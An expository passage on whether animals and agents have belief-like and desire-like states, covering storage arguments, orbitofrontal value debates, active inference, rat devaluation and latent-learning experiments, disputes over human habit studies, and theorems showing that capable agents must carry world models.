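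The saving is easiest to see in an invented example. Suppose an animal has already sorted its percepts into *W* conditions. In each condition it can take one of three actions, and each action leads to one of four outcomes (food, water, shelter or nothing). The animal has *k* needs, one of which is most pressing at any time.

A table of the best action for each condition under each need takes *Wk* entries. An animal that computes its response instead stores a prediction of what each action leads to in each condition, which takes 3*W* entries, and a value for each outcome under each need, which takes 4*k*. The total is 3*W* + 4*k* entries. The animal looks up the predicted outcome of each of the three actions and takes the action whose outcome has the highest value under its current need.

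| Needs (*k*) | Table, *W* = 5 | Computing, *W* = 5 | Table, *W* = 50 | Computing, *W* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 19 | 50 | 154 |
| 3 | 15 | 27 | 150 | 162 |
| 4 | 20 | 31 | 200 | 166 |
| 15 | 75 | 75 | 750 | 210 |
| 20 | 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 230 |

With five conditions, computing takes fewer entries than the table only when the animal has more than 15 needs. With 50 conditions, it takes fewer from four needs upwards. In general, with *W* conditions and *k* needs, computing takes fewer entries when *W* is greater than 4 and *k* is greater than 3*W*/(*W* − 4). This threshold stays above 3, the number of actions, however many conditions there are, so the table always takes fewer entries for an animal with three needs or fewer. The table also takes fewer entries whenever there are four conditions or fewer, regardless of the number of needs.

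This test is harder to pass than the one for belief-like states, which could save entries even when an animal had only two needs. Sterelny's view that simple animals get by with drives therefore has some support, even if his reason for it is wrong. An animal that distinguishes few conditions and has few needs would save no storage by having desire-like states, whether or not its internal signals were transparent.

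The count changes if the animal already has the predictions, perhaps because it uses the same knowledge of its surroundings to avoid predators or find its young. Desire-like states then add only the 4*k* values, which are fewer than *Wk* whenever there are more than four conditions, even for an animal with one need. Belief-like states can thus reduce the number of entries needed to add desire-like states. This fits Spurrett's suggestion that tracking the value of outcomes could benefit any system in which selection has already produced belief-like states.

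Computing also makes some revisions easier. If there are 50 conditions and the animal acquires a new need, the table requires 50 new entries, whereas the computing animal requires four. If one kind of food becomes poisonous, the computing animal can lower one value for each need the food used to serve, while the animal with the table must change its response in every condition where it would have gone for that food. Researchers test for this kind of revision in outcome devaluation experiments, where they make a food unattractive and then check whether an animal still works for it.

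As with belief-like states, storing fewer entries doesn't make the decision quicker, since the animal has to look up and compare three predictions and three values instead of looking up one action. It needs even more steps if an outcome depends on a series of actions. The count also assumes that the animal knows what its actions lead to, and a wrong prediction can mislead it whatever it needs at the time.

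### Comparing needs on a common scale

The rabbit choosing between the brambles and its burrow was hungry and frightened at once, but the comparison so far has assumed that only one need matters at a time. If each of *k* needs can be pressing or not, there are 2*ᵏ* combinations. A table that gives the best action for every combination in each of *W* conditions takes *W* × 2*ᵏ* entries, which is 80 for five conditions and four needs. An animal that computes the best action by adding up each outcome's values under all its pressing needs still stores only 3*W* + 4*k* entries, or 31. With five conditions, computing now takes fewer entries than the table once there are three needs, instead of 16.

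The animal can add the values only if they are on the same scale. This is one way to reach the *common-currency* argument that an agent with competing needs must compare them in a single unit. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover gave rats a choice between sugar solution and electrical stimulation of a rewarding part of the brain. The rats took account of what they gave up, including when one option combined both rewards. In a passage Spurrett quotes, Shizgal and Conover say that for orderly choice to be possible, the utility of competing resources "must be represented on a single, common dimension".

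Spurrett claims only that such a scale could make choices more efficient. He also explains that the unit can't be something concrete like calories, because an animal is sometimes short of energy but at other times short of water or time. A unit that works for every choice has to be more abstract than any of these.

His evidence from the brain includes studies of monkeys that chose between rewards by moving their eyes. Before each movement, the activity of neurons associated with each target varied with the reward the monkey could expect from looking there. Later work found that similar neurons reflected the value of both drinks and social rewards. A 2012 survey by Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher found that activity in the human ventral striatum, a part of the brain, varied with the value of money, and that studies using food, consumer goods, pain and social reputation gave consistent results.

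The "must" in Shizgal and Conover's claim is too strong. Suppose an animal chooses between two places by seeing which one is better in more respects, and that three places have these ranks, where 3 is best:

| Place | Food | Safety | Nearness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 3 |

B beats A on safety and nearness, C beats B on food and nearness, and A beats C on food and safety. The animal can make each of these choices reliably without putting food and safety on the same scale. But it then chooses B over A, C over B, and A over C, and no single set of values for the three places could produce all three choices. If it could keep exchanging one place for another, it would never settle. A common scale makes the animal's choices consistent and so prevents this, but the animal can choose without one.

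### Hayden and Niv's case against stored economic values

The neuroscientists Hayden and Niv (2021) argue in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* that the brain does not normally choose by consulting such a scale. The orbitofrontal cortex is a region behind the eyes that many researchers think represents the value of options. By "value", Hayden and Niv mean a single number for an item's worth that uses the same unit for every kind of good and does not depend on what else is on offer. They accept that the brain may be able to calculate such numbers when necessary, but deny that it does so by default.

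They argue first that many choices don't require desire-like states. Someone who needs to travel can choose a car over an orange without working out what either is worth. Other choices can rely on a *heuristic*, a simple rule that ignores some of the information. One such rule is to compare the options on one dimension, choose the clear winner if there is one, and otherwise move on to the next dimension. This rule can reproduce many known patterns in human choices between gambles, including some in which people choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

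Brain activity that rises and falls with value may also represent something else. Researchers infer values from choices, so anything that affects choice, such as attention or the vigour of a movement, will be correlated with those values. In an early experiment on the orbitofrontal cortex, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than a value used to make one. Some neurons in the region fire more for better options, some fire less, and most show no relation to value.

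The dependence on alternatives does not rule out representations of value. Neurons have a limited range of firing rates, and sensory systems commonly adjust to the range of recent stimuli. Spurrett expects representations of value to adjust in the same way, which would make them relative. Hayden and Niv acknowledge this explanation but consider theirs simpler.

Their own proposal is that animals and people often learn a policy directly. In a type of reinforcement learning called *actor-critic*, a critic estimates how much reward to expect in each situation, and an actor stores tendencies to act. When an action turns out better than the critic's estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it, and when it turns out worse, less likely. Suppose four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. The actor may end up always choosing the third action, with tendencies of strength 0, 0, 1 and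 0. No other policy would yield more juice, but these strengths don't show that the fourth action is as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

Hayden and Niv support this with an experiment in which people learned to choose between two options that sometimes gave rewards, and separately between two that sometimes gave punishments. They then chose between the worse rewarding option and the better punishing one. People tended to choose the punishing option, even though it could only bring a loss. They had learned to pick it in its original pair and to avoid the rewarding option in the other pair, and they apparently carried these tendencies into the new choice. If they had stored the value of each option on a common scale, they should have chosen the rewarding one.

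This is a serious problem for the view that people always choose by consulting stored values, but less so for desire-like states in general. Such a state could rely on a value that the agent works out when it chooses, or on one that applies only to the available options. The critic in an actor-critic agent also needs a measure of reward, and Hayden and Niv grant that adding up different rewards over time requires some common currency. The agent might therefore use a common scale while learning but not while choosing. It would then resemble an animal with a table of actions, and such a table is often the smaller design when there are few conditions or needs.

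Hayden and Niv also propose a test of whether neurons represent value on a common scale. If they do, they should respond to two signs that each promise 0.1 ml of juice as they respond to a single, different sign that promises 0.2 ml. Hayden and Niv knew of no experiment that had tested this. The neurons' response also should not change when experimenters alter a preference without altering the reward, for example by making an option more familiar. Hayden and Niv note that activity in the orbitofrontal cortex does change when preferences shift this way, which counts against the common-scale interpretation.

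Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, describe another interpretation. Animals don't need the orbitofrontal cortex for simple choices between options whose values they have directly experienced. It may instead represent the structure of a task, which an animal can use to predict outcomes and their value. If so, the region would supply part of a world model, and activity that looked like a stored desire might be closer to a belief.

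### Predictions that do the work of desires

*Active inference*, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston, challenges the separation of beliefs from desires more directly. In this theory, an agent has a model that predicts what it will observe, and it acts to make some of those predictions come true. For example, a person expects a body temperature of about 37°C, and if they get cold, they can make that prediction come true by putting on a coat. The theory needs no separate reward, because a preferred observation is one to which the model gives a high probability.

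In a common version, the agent chooses the policy π with the lowest score

G(π) = −E[ln P(o)] − I(π).

Here P(o) is the probability that the agent's model gives to an observation *o* as the kind of thing it should observe. E is the average over the observations the agent predicts if it follows π, and I(π) is how much it expects to learn by doing so. The score is therefore low when a policy leads to preferred observations or provides useful information.

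Suppose a rabbit's model gives a probability of 0.9 to being fed and 0.1 to being hungry. The rabbit predicts that it will be fed with probability 0.7 if it goes east and 0.2 if it goes west, and it would learn nothing from either trip. Going east scores −(0.7 ln 0.9 + 0.3 ln 0.1), or about 0.76, and going west scores about 1.86. The lower score is better, so the rabbit goes east.

But this calculation contains two kinds of probability, and the rabbit must treat them differently. If it keeps going east and finding nothing, it should lower the 0.7 but leave the 0.9 alone. If the 0.9 fell to 0.5, both directions would score 0.69, and the rabbit would no longer have any reason to look for food. The 0.7 is belief-like because it has to fit the world, and the 0.9 is desire-like because it gives the rabbit a reason to change its situation, although both are written as probabilities.

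The best reply to active inference is therefore that it changes how we describe desires without removing their function. Using one notation helps because it puts information and reward on the same scale, which lets an agent decide when exploring is worthwhile. But the theory would show that an agent had no separate desire-like states only if the agent could not revise what it expected to get without also changing what it pursued.

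Some parts of an agent may be like that. In active inference, a person raises an arm because the brain predicts that the arm is up, and reflexes then fulfil the prediction. The same state describes the arm's position and brings it about, as in Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. In the robot that shook hands, adjusting one parameter could also move a state gradually from one direction of fit to the other. Active inference therefore gives some reason to treat the separation as a matter of degree, especially in the control of movement.

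### Goals that determine what counts as a state

Reinforcement learning usually gives an agent a set of states and a separate reward function. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes instead that the description of the world and its evaluation both arise from the agent's goal. It groups probability distributions over sequences of experience that are equivalent with respect to that goal, and calls each group a *telic state*, from the Greek word for an end or purpose.

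A rabbit whose only goal is to escape from a fox could treat being in its burrow and being deep in the brambles as the same state, because it is equally safe in both. If its goal is to feed its young, who are in the burrow, the two places belong to different states. If the proposal is correct, what the rabbit wants helps determine which differences it represents, rather than being added to a neutral description of its surroundings that it has already formed.

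The five conditions in the earlier example, such as a fox nearby, a hawk overhead and good grazing, are categories that matter to rabbits. A botanist would divide up the same field differently. Jin and colleagues proved that an agent can learn a world before it knows its goal, but their proof doesn't resolve the objection either, because their agent started with a list of states.

A state can exist because of a goal and still operate independently of it. Hunger, fear and the need to feed its young may explain why a rabbit distinguishes its burrow from the brambles. But the rabbit's record of where it is should change when it moves, not when it gets hungry, and it can use the same record for any of these needs. The functional argument requires only this independence.

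Having many goals also makes an agent's description of the world more neutral. Suppose each goal divides the rabbit's 64 possible percepts into two classes, good and bad for that goal. A rabbit with one goal needs to distinguish only two classes. With two goals that divide the percepts in different ways, it may need four, and with six it may need all 64. An agent with enough different goals will have to represent nearly every difference it can perceive, and that description will hardly depend on which of those goals it has at the moment.

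The challenge is much stronger for an agent with a single fixed goal, because its only two classes could just as well be called "good" and "bad". Animals fall somewhere in between. One way to test where an animal falls is to let it explore a place with water when it isn't thirsty, then make it thirsty and see whether it knows where to go.

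## Experiments that separate goal-directed action from habit

A rabbit that stored the value of each outcome might need fewer entries than one that stored a table of responses, but this doesn't show that any rabbit stores such values. Selection can only favour variants that arise, so a useful trait may never evolve, as venom never has in rabbits. A lineage may instead have survived for millions of years on a large stock of reflexes.

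Browne's *The Evolution of the Human Mind*, a critical notice of Sterelny's book, opens with a similar complaint from the biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote in 1990 that books on the evolution of human cognition are "nothing more than a mixture of pure speculation and inventive stories". Lewontin allowed that some of the stories might be true, but said it was unclear how anybody would find out. Browne thinks the complaint fits Evolutionary Psychology, the school of Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, which holds that the human mind is mostly a large set of specialised problem-solvers that evolved in the Pleistocene. That theory requires many independent genetic changes in a short time, and Browne finds little evidence that the problem-solvers exist. But he calls general scepticism "too pessimistic" given Sterelny's work.

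Browne distinguishes two accounts in Sterelny's book. One is a history of the human lineage that emphasizes cooperation. The other is a general account of how detection systems in any lineage could develop into decoupled representations. Lewontin's complaint still applies to the history, because nobody can repeat human evolution in the Pleistocene. The general account is easier to test, because it concerns kinds of internal state that living animals may or may not have. Browne is optimistic mostly because Sterelny explains human flexibility better than Evolutionary Psychology does, but that isn't evidence about the internal states of rats.

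### What a change in behaviour can reveal

A well-trained animal does the right thing whether it has a world model or a set of stored responses, so early psychologists who agreed about how rats behaved in mazes still disagreed about why. The review *Goals and Habits in the Brain* describes the stimulus-response theories that dominated the first half of the twentieth century. Their supporters compared the brain to a telephone switchboard that connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman thought that rats learn something more like a map, but he agreed that they make fewer errors and run faster with practice, which the switchboard theory also predicted.

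An experimenter can separate the theories by changing one thing the animal knows or wants, giving it no chance to practise, and watching what it does first.

| What the experimenter changes | What an animal with only stored responses should do | What an immediate, appropriate change is evidence for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a familiar place contains food | Improve gradually | A record of the layout |
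| What a familiar outcome is worth | Carry on as before | A record of what the action leads to, and a separate value for the outcome |
| Whether the action still makes the outcome more likely | Carry on while rewards keep following the action | A record of what difference the action makes |

The first and third changes mainly test for belief-like states. The second tests for belief-like and desire-like states together, because changing the food's value can't change how an animal acts at a lever unless the animal connects the lever with the food.

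### Latent learning in mazes

In 1930, Tolman and Charles Honzik ran rats through a maze once a day. One group found food in the goal box every day, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. On day 12, the third group did as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook summary. Tolman and Honzik concluded that these rats had learned the layout without food but didn't use what they knew until they had a reason to.

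A single meal is unlikely to have taught these rats the route. If one reward could strengthen every correct turn at once, the rats fed from the start should have mastered the maze by the second day, but rats normally need many trials.

The unfed rats may just have got used to the maze and stopped being frightened of it. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* describes an experiment by Karn and Munn that could help to check this. Two of its five groups got used to confinement without exploring the maze. A third explored it for five days, with each trial ending where food would later be placed. The kind of pre-exposure had a significant effect on later learning, which would be surprising if only calmness mattered.

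A hidden reward is harder to rule out. If a trial ends when the rat reaches the goal box, reaching even an empty box may be mildly rewarding because the rat then leaves the maze. The rat could slowly acquire a weak tendency to make the right turns, which would become obvious once food gave it a reason to hurry. A better design would have the animal learn about something it disliked at the time.

There is also a more sophisticated rival that stores neither responses nor a complete world model. A *successor representation* records, for each place, how often the animal can expect to visit every other place afterwards, with later visits counting for less. The value of a place *s* is then

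V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

where M(s, s′) is the expected number of later visits to *s*′, discounted for delay, R(s′) is the reward there, and the sum covers every place *s*′.

Suppose a rat usually reaches the goal box two steps after turning left at a junction and six steps after turning right, and each step of delay multiplies the count by 0.9. Its entries for the goal box are about 0.81 for left and 0.53 for right. While the box is empty, both turns are worth nothing. After one meal worth 10 units, left is worth 8.1 and right 5.3, so the rat can immediately start turning left. But if somebody then blocks the left passage, the entry for left stays at 0.81 until the rat revises it through experience. The rat has stored totals rather than individual steps, so it can't work out how the blockage changes the value of turning left. The totals also depend on how the rat moved while exploring,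 which could explain why the kind of pre-exposure matters.

A rat that used a successor representation instead of a complete map would arguably still have belief-like states. Its totals of expected future visits to each place track how places are connected, and it could use them to find water as well as food. Latent learning is therefore decent evidence that rats have belief-like states, but weaker evidence that they can work out routes they have never taken.

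Tolman tried to demonstrate that ability in the 1940s with the sunburst maze. He and his colleagues trained 56 rats to follow a roundabout path to food, then blocked the path to see whether the rats would choose a new, more direct one. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, finds that the result replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. In the original experiment, the only light in the room was a lamp behind the food, so a rat could have chosen a direct path just by heading for the lamp.

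### Outcome devaluation

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, changed how much rats valued a food, whereas latent learning experiments change where the food is. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food regardless of whether they pressed. Then, while the lever was unavailable, some rats became ill after eating the food they had worked for, and others after eating the free food. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but no food came. Those with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than those with an aversion to the free food.

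Leaving food out of the test prevented the rats from learning on the spot that pressing now produced something nasty. The rats that became ill after the free food control for the effects of illness itself. If illness just made rats less active or put them off eating, both groups should have pressed equally little.

The chamber might still remind rats of the food that made them ill and so reduce their motivation in general. Later experiments control for this by training each animal to perform two actions, each for a different outcome, and then devaluing only one of the outcomes. An animal that has just lost interest in the whole situation should perform both actions less.

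Devaluation experiments provide direct evidence for the distinction that Spurrett's rankings of actions leave out. A rat that had stored only how strongly to favour pressing would have kept pressing, because nothing bad had ever happened to it after a press. The actor in the actor-critic model that Hayden and Niv prefer would also have kept pressing. A rat that stops must connect pressing with a particular food and give that food a value that can change independently of that connection.

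Spurrett explains that Sterelny seems to accept Dickinson's distinction between goal-directed action and habit but doubts that many species besides humans have preferences. Rats that pass the devaluation test are awkward for this position because they act in a goal-directed way. Sterelny could reply that pressing a lever is a single step and that preferences require reasoning about longer plans. But then rats would lack the ability to plan, and the devaluation test would still show that they have something desire-like.

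### Incentive learning

Dickinson and his colleague Bernard Balleine argue that when a rat's needs change, it often has to eat or drink an outcome in that new state before it revises the outcome's value. They call this process *incentive learning*. For example, suppose that rats have learned two actions that each produce a different outcome, but have sampled only one of the outcomes while very thirsty. When they are very thirsty again, they tend to favour the action that leads to that outcome.

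Without that experience, a rat may go on treating an outcome as it did before, even though its body now needs it more. The rat may still be choosing by the outcome's value but using an outdated one, which makes its behavior look like a habit. As counted earlier, an animal that computes its responses needs a value for each outcome under each need. It would learn these values one at a time through incentive learning, so a desire-like state can allow flexible action while being slow to reflect what the body needs.

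### A salt cue that became attractive

*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) reports a case in which no tasting was necessary. Twelve rats were trained with three metal levers. When the first lever slid into the chamber with a particular sound, a tube squirted salt solution three times as concentrated as seawater into the rat's mouth. The second lever came before sugar solution, and the third before nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. They learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

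After at least 50 pairings, Robinson and Berridge injected the rats with two drugs that together produce a strong appetite for salt. The rats had never been short of salt. The next day, the levers appeared without any solution, so the rats could not discover that salt now tasted good.

The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared (*p* = 0.038), then grasped, sniffed and nibbled it (*p* = 0.008). They pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Later that day, when the salt solution again followed the lever, their attraction to the lever did not increase. When their sodium levels had returned to normal, the lever became partly repulsive again, although they had not tasted the concentrated solution since the day of the test.

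The attraction might have generalised from the sugar lever, which the rats already liked. Robinson and Berridge accept that experience with the sugar lever may have helped the rats to treat a piece of metal as attractive. But approaches did not increase significantly for either the third lever (*p* = 0.265) or the sugar lever (*p* = 0.487). The third lever is the more convincing control, because the sugar lever was already so popular that an increase might have been hard to see.

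A stored value can't explain the change, because the only value the rats could have stored for the salt lever was negative. Robinson and Berridge use a model from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, which adjusts a cue's learned value to the animal's current condition. Leaving aside a term for later events, the cue's present value is

r + log κ,

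where *r* is the learned value and κ represents the animal's condition. In the condition the animal trained in, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If *r* is −2 and salt depletion raises κ to 55, the logarithm (to base *e*) is about 4 and the present value is about +2. Multiplying *r* by κ would not work, since it would only make a repulsive lever more repulsive.

The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain how the rat knows which lever's value has changed. If κ affected every cue equally, the third lever should have become attractive too. The rat therefore needs a record that one lever goes with saltiness, separate from the record that its outcome was disgusting. Robinson and Berridge similarly conclude that the rats used a memory of the taste itself.

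That record passes Papineau's test for belief-like states, because it contributes to avoidance when the rat has enough salt and to approach when the rat lacks salt. The salt was unpleasant throughout training, so the experiment also avoids the hidden reward that might explain latent learning.

This experiment is weaker evidence about desire-like states. Nibbling the lever had never produced salt, so the rats were not choosing a means to an end. They may have an innate tendency to approach anything associated with saltiness when they are short of sodium, which would be a drive that uses a belief-like state. In some other experiments, rats had to act to get salt and had not tasted it since becoming depleted, and they did not work harder for it. Robinson and Berridge suggest that a distinctive cue makes the difference, and cite an earlier report in which depletion directly increased pressing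 on a lever that rats associated with salt.

### Contingency degradation

Instead of changing what an outcome is worth, experimenters can change whether the action makes any difference to getting it. One measure of that difference is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action).

If a rat gets food in 5% of the seconds in which it presses and in none of the others, ΔP, the difference between those two rates, is 0.05. If the experimenter starts giving free food in 5% of the other seconds, ΔP falls to zero, even though pressing is followed by food as often as before. If the rat's tendency to press grew stronger whenever food followed a press, the rat should keep pressing. Rats stop pressing, except when a flash precedes each free delivery, apparently because they then attribute the free food to another cause.

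Free food might also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or keeping it busy at the food tray. Experimenters can control for this by training two actions for two foods, because giving one food for free should then mainly affect the action that produces it.

But contingency degradation is less decisive than devaluation, because an animal with only stored values could pass it. Such an animal might store one value for pressing and another for doing nothing. Once free food arrives, doing nothing becomes just as rewarding and takes less effort, so the animal gradually stops pressing without representing what pressing causes. The flash is harder to explain this way, since free food is worth the same whether or not a light comes first.

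### When long training makes a difference

If a rat presses a lever many more times, devaluing the food may no longer reduce its pressing. Psychologists usually conclude that the action has become a habit. The same rat's pressing may therefore be goal-directed one month and habitual the next, so passing the devaluation test once doesn't show that an animal always acts on the value of outcomes.

The effect of long training is not very reliable, however. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* notes that the effect has not always replicated in animals. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats worked for alcohol, and the researchers devalued it by letting them drink some before the test. The rats pressed much less after drinking alcohol than after drinking sugar solution, whether they had completed 50 training sessions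 or at least 100. With training, some rats became less sensitive to devaluation and others more sensitive, which the averages did not show.

How rats earn the outcome may be part of the explanation. When rewards depend on the number of presses, as they did here, pressing faster earns more rewards, and rats tend to stay sensitive to devaluation. When a reward becomes available only after some time has passed, extra presses achieve little, and habits are more common.

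### The dispute over habits in people

In the best-known experiment on people, Tricomi and colleagues trained participants to press keys for two snacks, for either one day or three days. Participants then ate one of the snacks until it no longer appealed to them. Afterwards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing for it.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) lists three papers that failed to replicate this. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failures to produce habits by longer training, including attempts to repeat the snack experiment. Contingency degradation tests have not detected habits after longer training either. In the three preregistered experiments of *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, pressing a key first made a reward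 more likely and then less likely. People with three days of extra training reduced their pressing as much as people with less training.

Two of the teams that tried to replicate the snack experiment, led by Pool and by Gera, noticed that most participants kept pressing for the devalued snack even after one day of training. They suggested that the task creates habits so quickly that more training adds nothing. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues think many of these participants still wanted the snack, because they could save it for later and some may have stopped eating before they were full.

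To make devaluation more effective, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues used money instead of snacks and made one of the outcomes a loss. They tested 107 students, 55 after one day of training and 52 after three. Both groups pressed much less for the outcome that now lost them money, with no significant difference between them (*p* = 0.166). A cluster analysis put 31 of the one-day group (56%) and 40 of the three-day group (77%) in the cluster more sensitive to devaluation. If a single day had already created strong habits, it is hard to see why longer training would go with fewer of them.

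People who still liked the devalued outcome changed their behaviour less. The correlation between the effectiveness of devaluation and the change in pressing was 0.32, and when the researchers reanalysed earlier data, it was 0.20 in Pool's and 0.28 in Gera's. These correlations support their explanation but are too small to show that every apparent habit was a failure of devaluation. The evidence that training makes no difference is also weak, because a Bayesian comparison favoured the model without a training effect by only 1.62 to 1.

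Using money may have introduced a different problem. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* raises the possibility that when people learn of a devaluation through abstract instructions, they think about their goals more and override any habit. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues agree that people can suppress habits when they have time to think. They cite an experiment by Hardwick and colleagues, who trained people to make a different movement for each of four stimuli and then swapped two of the movements. People with four days of practice made the old movements by mistake more often than people with one session, but only when they had to respond quickly.

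The devaluation test therefore gives better evidence of goal-directed action than of habit. Someone who immediately stops working for a devalued outcome is probably acting on its value, provided that the controls rule out a general loss of interest. Someone who carries on might have a habit, but might instead still want the outcome, have misunderstood the instructions, or be bored. Someone who stops might also have a habit, if they had time to suppress it. These ambiguities are a minor problem for the question of whether desire-like states exist, because the evidence comes from the animals and people who stop. They are a bigger problem for estimates of how much human behaviour is habitual, and for theories of when the brain shifts between habit and planning.

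### Evidence from other species

The devaluation experiments described here all used rats or people. The rat results refute the idea that only humans and other apes act on the value of outcomes, but evidence from two mammal species can't show how widespread the ability is, or whether it evolved once or several times.

For other animals, the evidence is less direct. Scrub jays avoid caches that should have rotted, but the experimenters changed the condition of the food, not how much the birds wanted it fresh. Robinson and Berridge mention reports of elephants in Kenya that had chewed salty rocks in a volcanic cave and later followed the smell of volcanic smoke back to the mountain for more. This resembles the salt experiment, but nobody controlled what the elephants had learned or how much salt they needed.

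Insects have passed some demanding tests of knowledge. Bumblebees trained by Solvi and colleagues recognised shapes across senses, but the researchers never changed the value of either shape to the bees. Desert ants can head for either a feeder or the nest, but finding food might switch an ant from one fixed mode to the other without the ant storing a value for either destination.

The effects of hunger are similarly ambiguous in much simpler animals. When a full worm ignores the smell of food, it might value the food less, or its fullness might just switch off the approach response. Feeding an animal until it stops searching can't distinguish these explanations. It would be more informative if the animal gave up only the food it had eaten its fill of and kept working for another, especially if it had learned to get both foods in the same way but in different places.

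## Theorems that capable agents must carry a model of the world

Experiments that devalue a rat's food can only show what rats do, but a mathematical proof could show that no agent, natural or artificial, can do certain tasks well without information about how the world works.

The proof would have to show more than that such information is useful. Control theorists established long ago that an agent that sees only part of its surroundings can act optimally by using a belief state. But Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that this doesn't mean the agent needs one. The robot in the T-shaped maze, for example, could do equally well without one. If a design without belief-like states always does as well, success in a complicated world is not evidence that an agent has them.

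### Regulators and rational choosers

In 1970, Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The title is very close to the claim the functional argument needs, but the proof establishes something much weaker, according to Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*. Under several strong assumptions, an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment (roughly, how unpredictable the environment's state is) must have a deterministic policy, meaning that it always does the same thing in the same situation. Conant and Ashby count this policy as a model because it assigns an action to each state of the environment.

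Suppose a controller has to keep the state of a tray of water as predictable as possible, and the water always freezes if the compressor runs at full power. A controller that always runs the compressor at full power is then a perfect regulator. Its policy is to do the same thing whether the water is warm or cold, so nobody could learn anything about the water from the policy, but the policy still counts as a "model".

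In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage listed axioms of rational preference. One is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. He proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy all the axioms chooses as if it assigned probabilities to states of the world and utilities to outcomes, and always took the action with the highest expected utility. Theorems like this are called *representation theorems*.

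A few choices are not enough to determine the probabilities and utilities. A rabbit might avoid the pond because it expects a 1% chance of losing 1,000 units there, or because it expects a 10% chance of losing 100. Savage separates such cases by considering preferences among all possible actions, including bets. If the rabbit would rather get a carrot when a fair coin lands heads than when there is a fox at the pond, it acts as if a fox were less than 50% likely.

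These probabilities describe a pattern in the rabbit's choices. They need not be accurate or correspond to anything inside the rabbit. Richens and colleagues point out that one could fit a world model and a utility function even to an agent that acts completely at random, although acting at random takes no knowledge of the world. They add that most current AI systems don't satisfy the axioms.

### Reading the odds from an agent's choices

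Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind start from an agent's performance rather than its rationality. They prove that anyone who knows a sufficiently capable agent's policy can use it to work out how the agent's world actually behaves.

In their setting, the world has a finite number of states, and each action in each state leads to other states with fixed probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other.

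The agent's policy takes in a goal as well as the history so far. The simplest goals are to reach one of a set of states, or to take a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. These simple goals can be combined into a sequence, and the *goal depth*, n, is the number of subgoals in it. A goal can also be a choice between sequences, in which case n is the length of the longest. A maintenance robot, for example, might succeed either by repairing a machine step by step or by finding an engineer and reporting the fault.

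The *failure rate*, δ, limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy, so it is a form of regret. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent never chooses at random, but nothing about how it was built or trained.

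Their proof works by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens with probability P at each push. An experimenter who wants to know P gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

- It can press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times.
- It can press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

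The robot commits itself when it presses a button. After that, it can't improve its odds, because it has to push the door ten times in either case. The better button therefore depends only on k and P. If P is 0.3, the chances are as follows:

| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Blue |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Blue |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Red |
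| 4 | 85% | 15% | Red |

A perfect robot switches from blue to red at k = 3, and three openings in ten pushes gives an estimate of 0.3. The experimenter only needs to see the robot's first action in response to each goal, and doesn't need to watch the door or look inside the robot. The experimenter can then repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations.

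The estimate of P is less precise if the robot is imperfect. If δ is 0.5, the robot may press the worse button whenever that button's chance of success is at least half the better button's. So it may press either button at k = 2 or k = 3, but not at k = 1 or k = 4. The robot can switch buttons at k = 2, 3 or 4, so the estimate of P lies between 0.2 and 0.4.

In general, if P̂ is the estimate, its error is at most

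|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Ten pushes correspond to a goal depth of 21, because pressing the button is one subgoal and each push adds two (get to the door and push it, then have it open or stay shut). For P = 0.5, the bound gives these maximum errors:

| Goal depth | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

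An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 1,001 therefore has as good a guarantee as a perfect agent at depth 101. For any δ below 1, the error shrinks towards zero if the agent maintains that δ on deeper and deeper goals.

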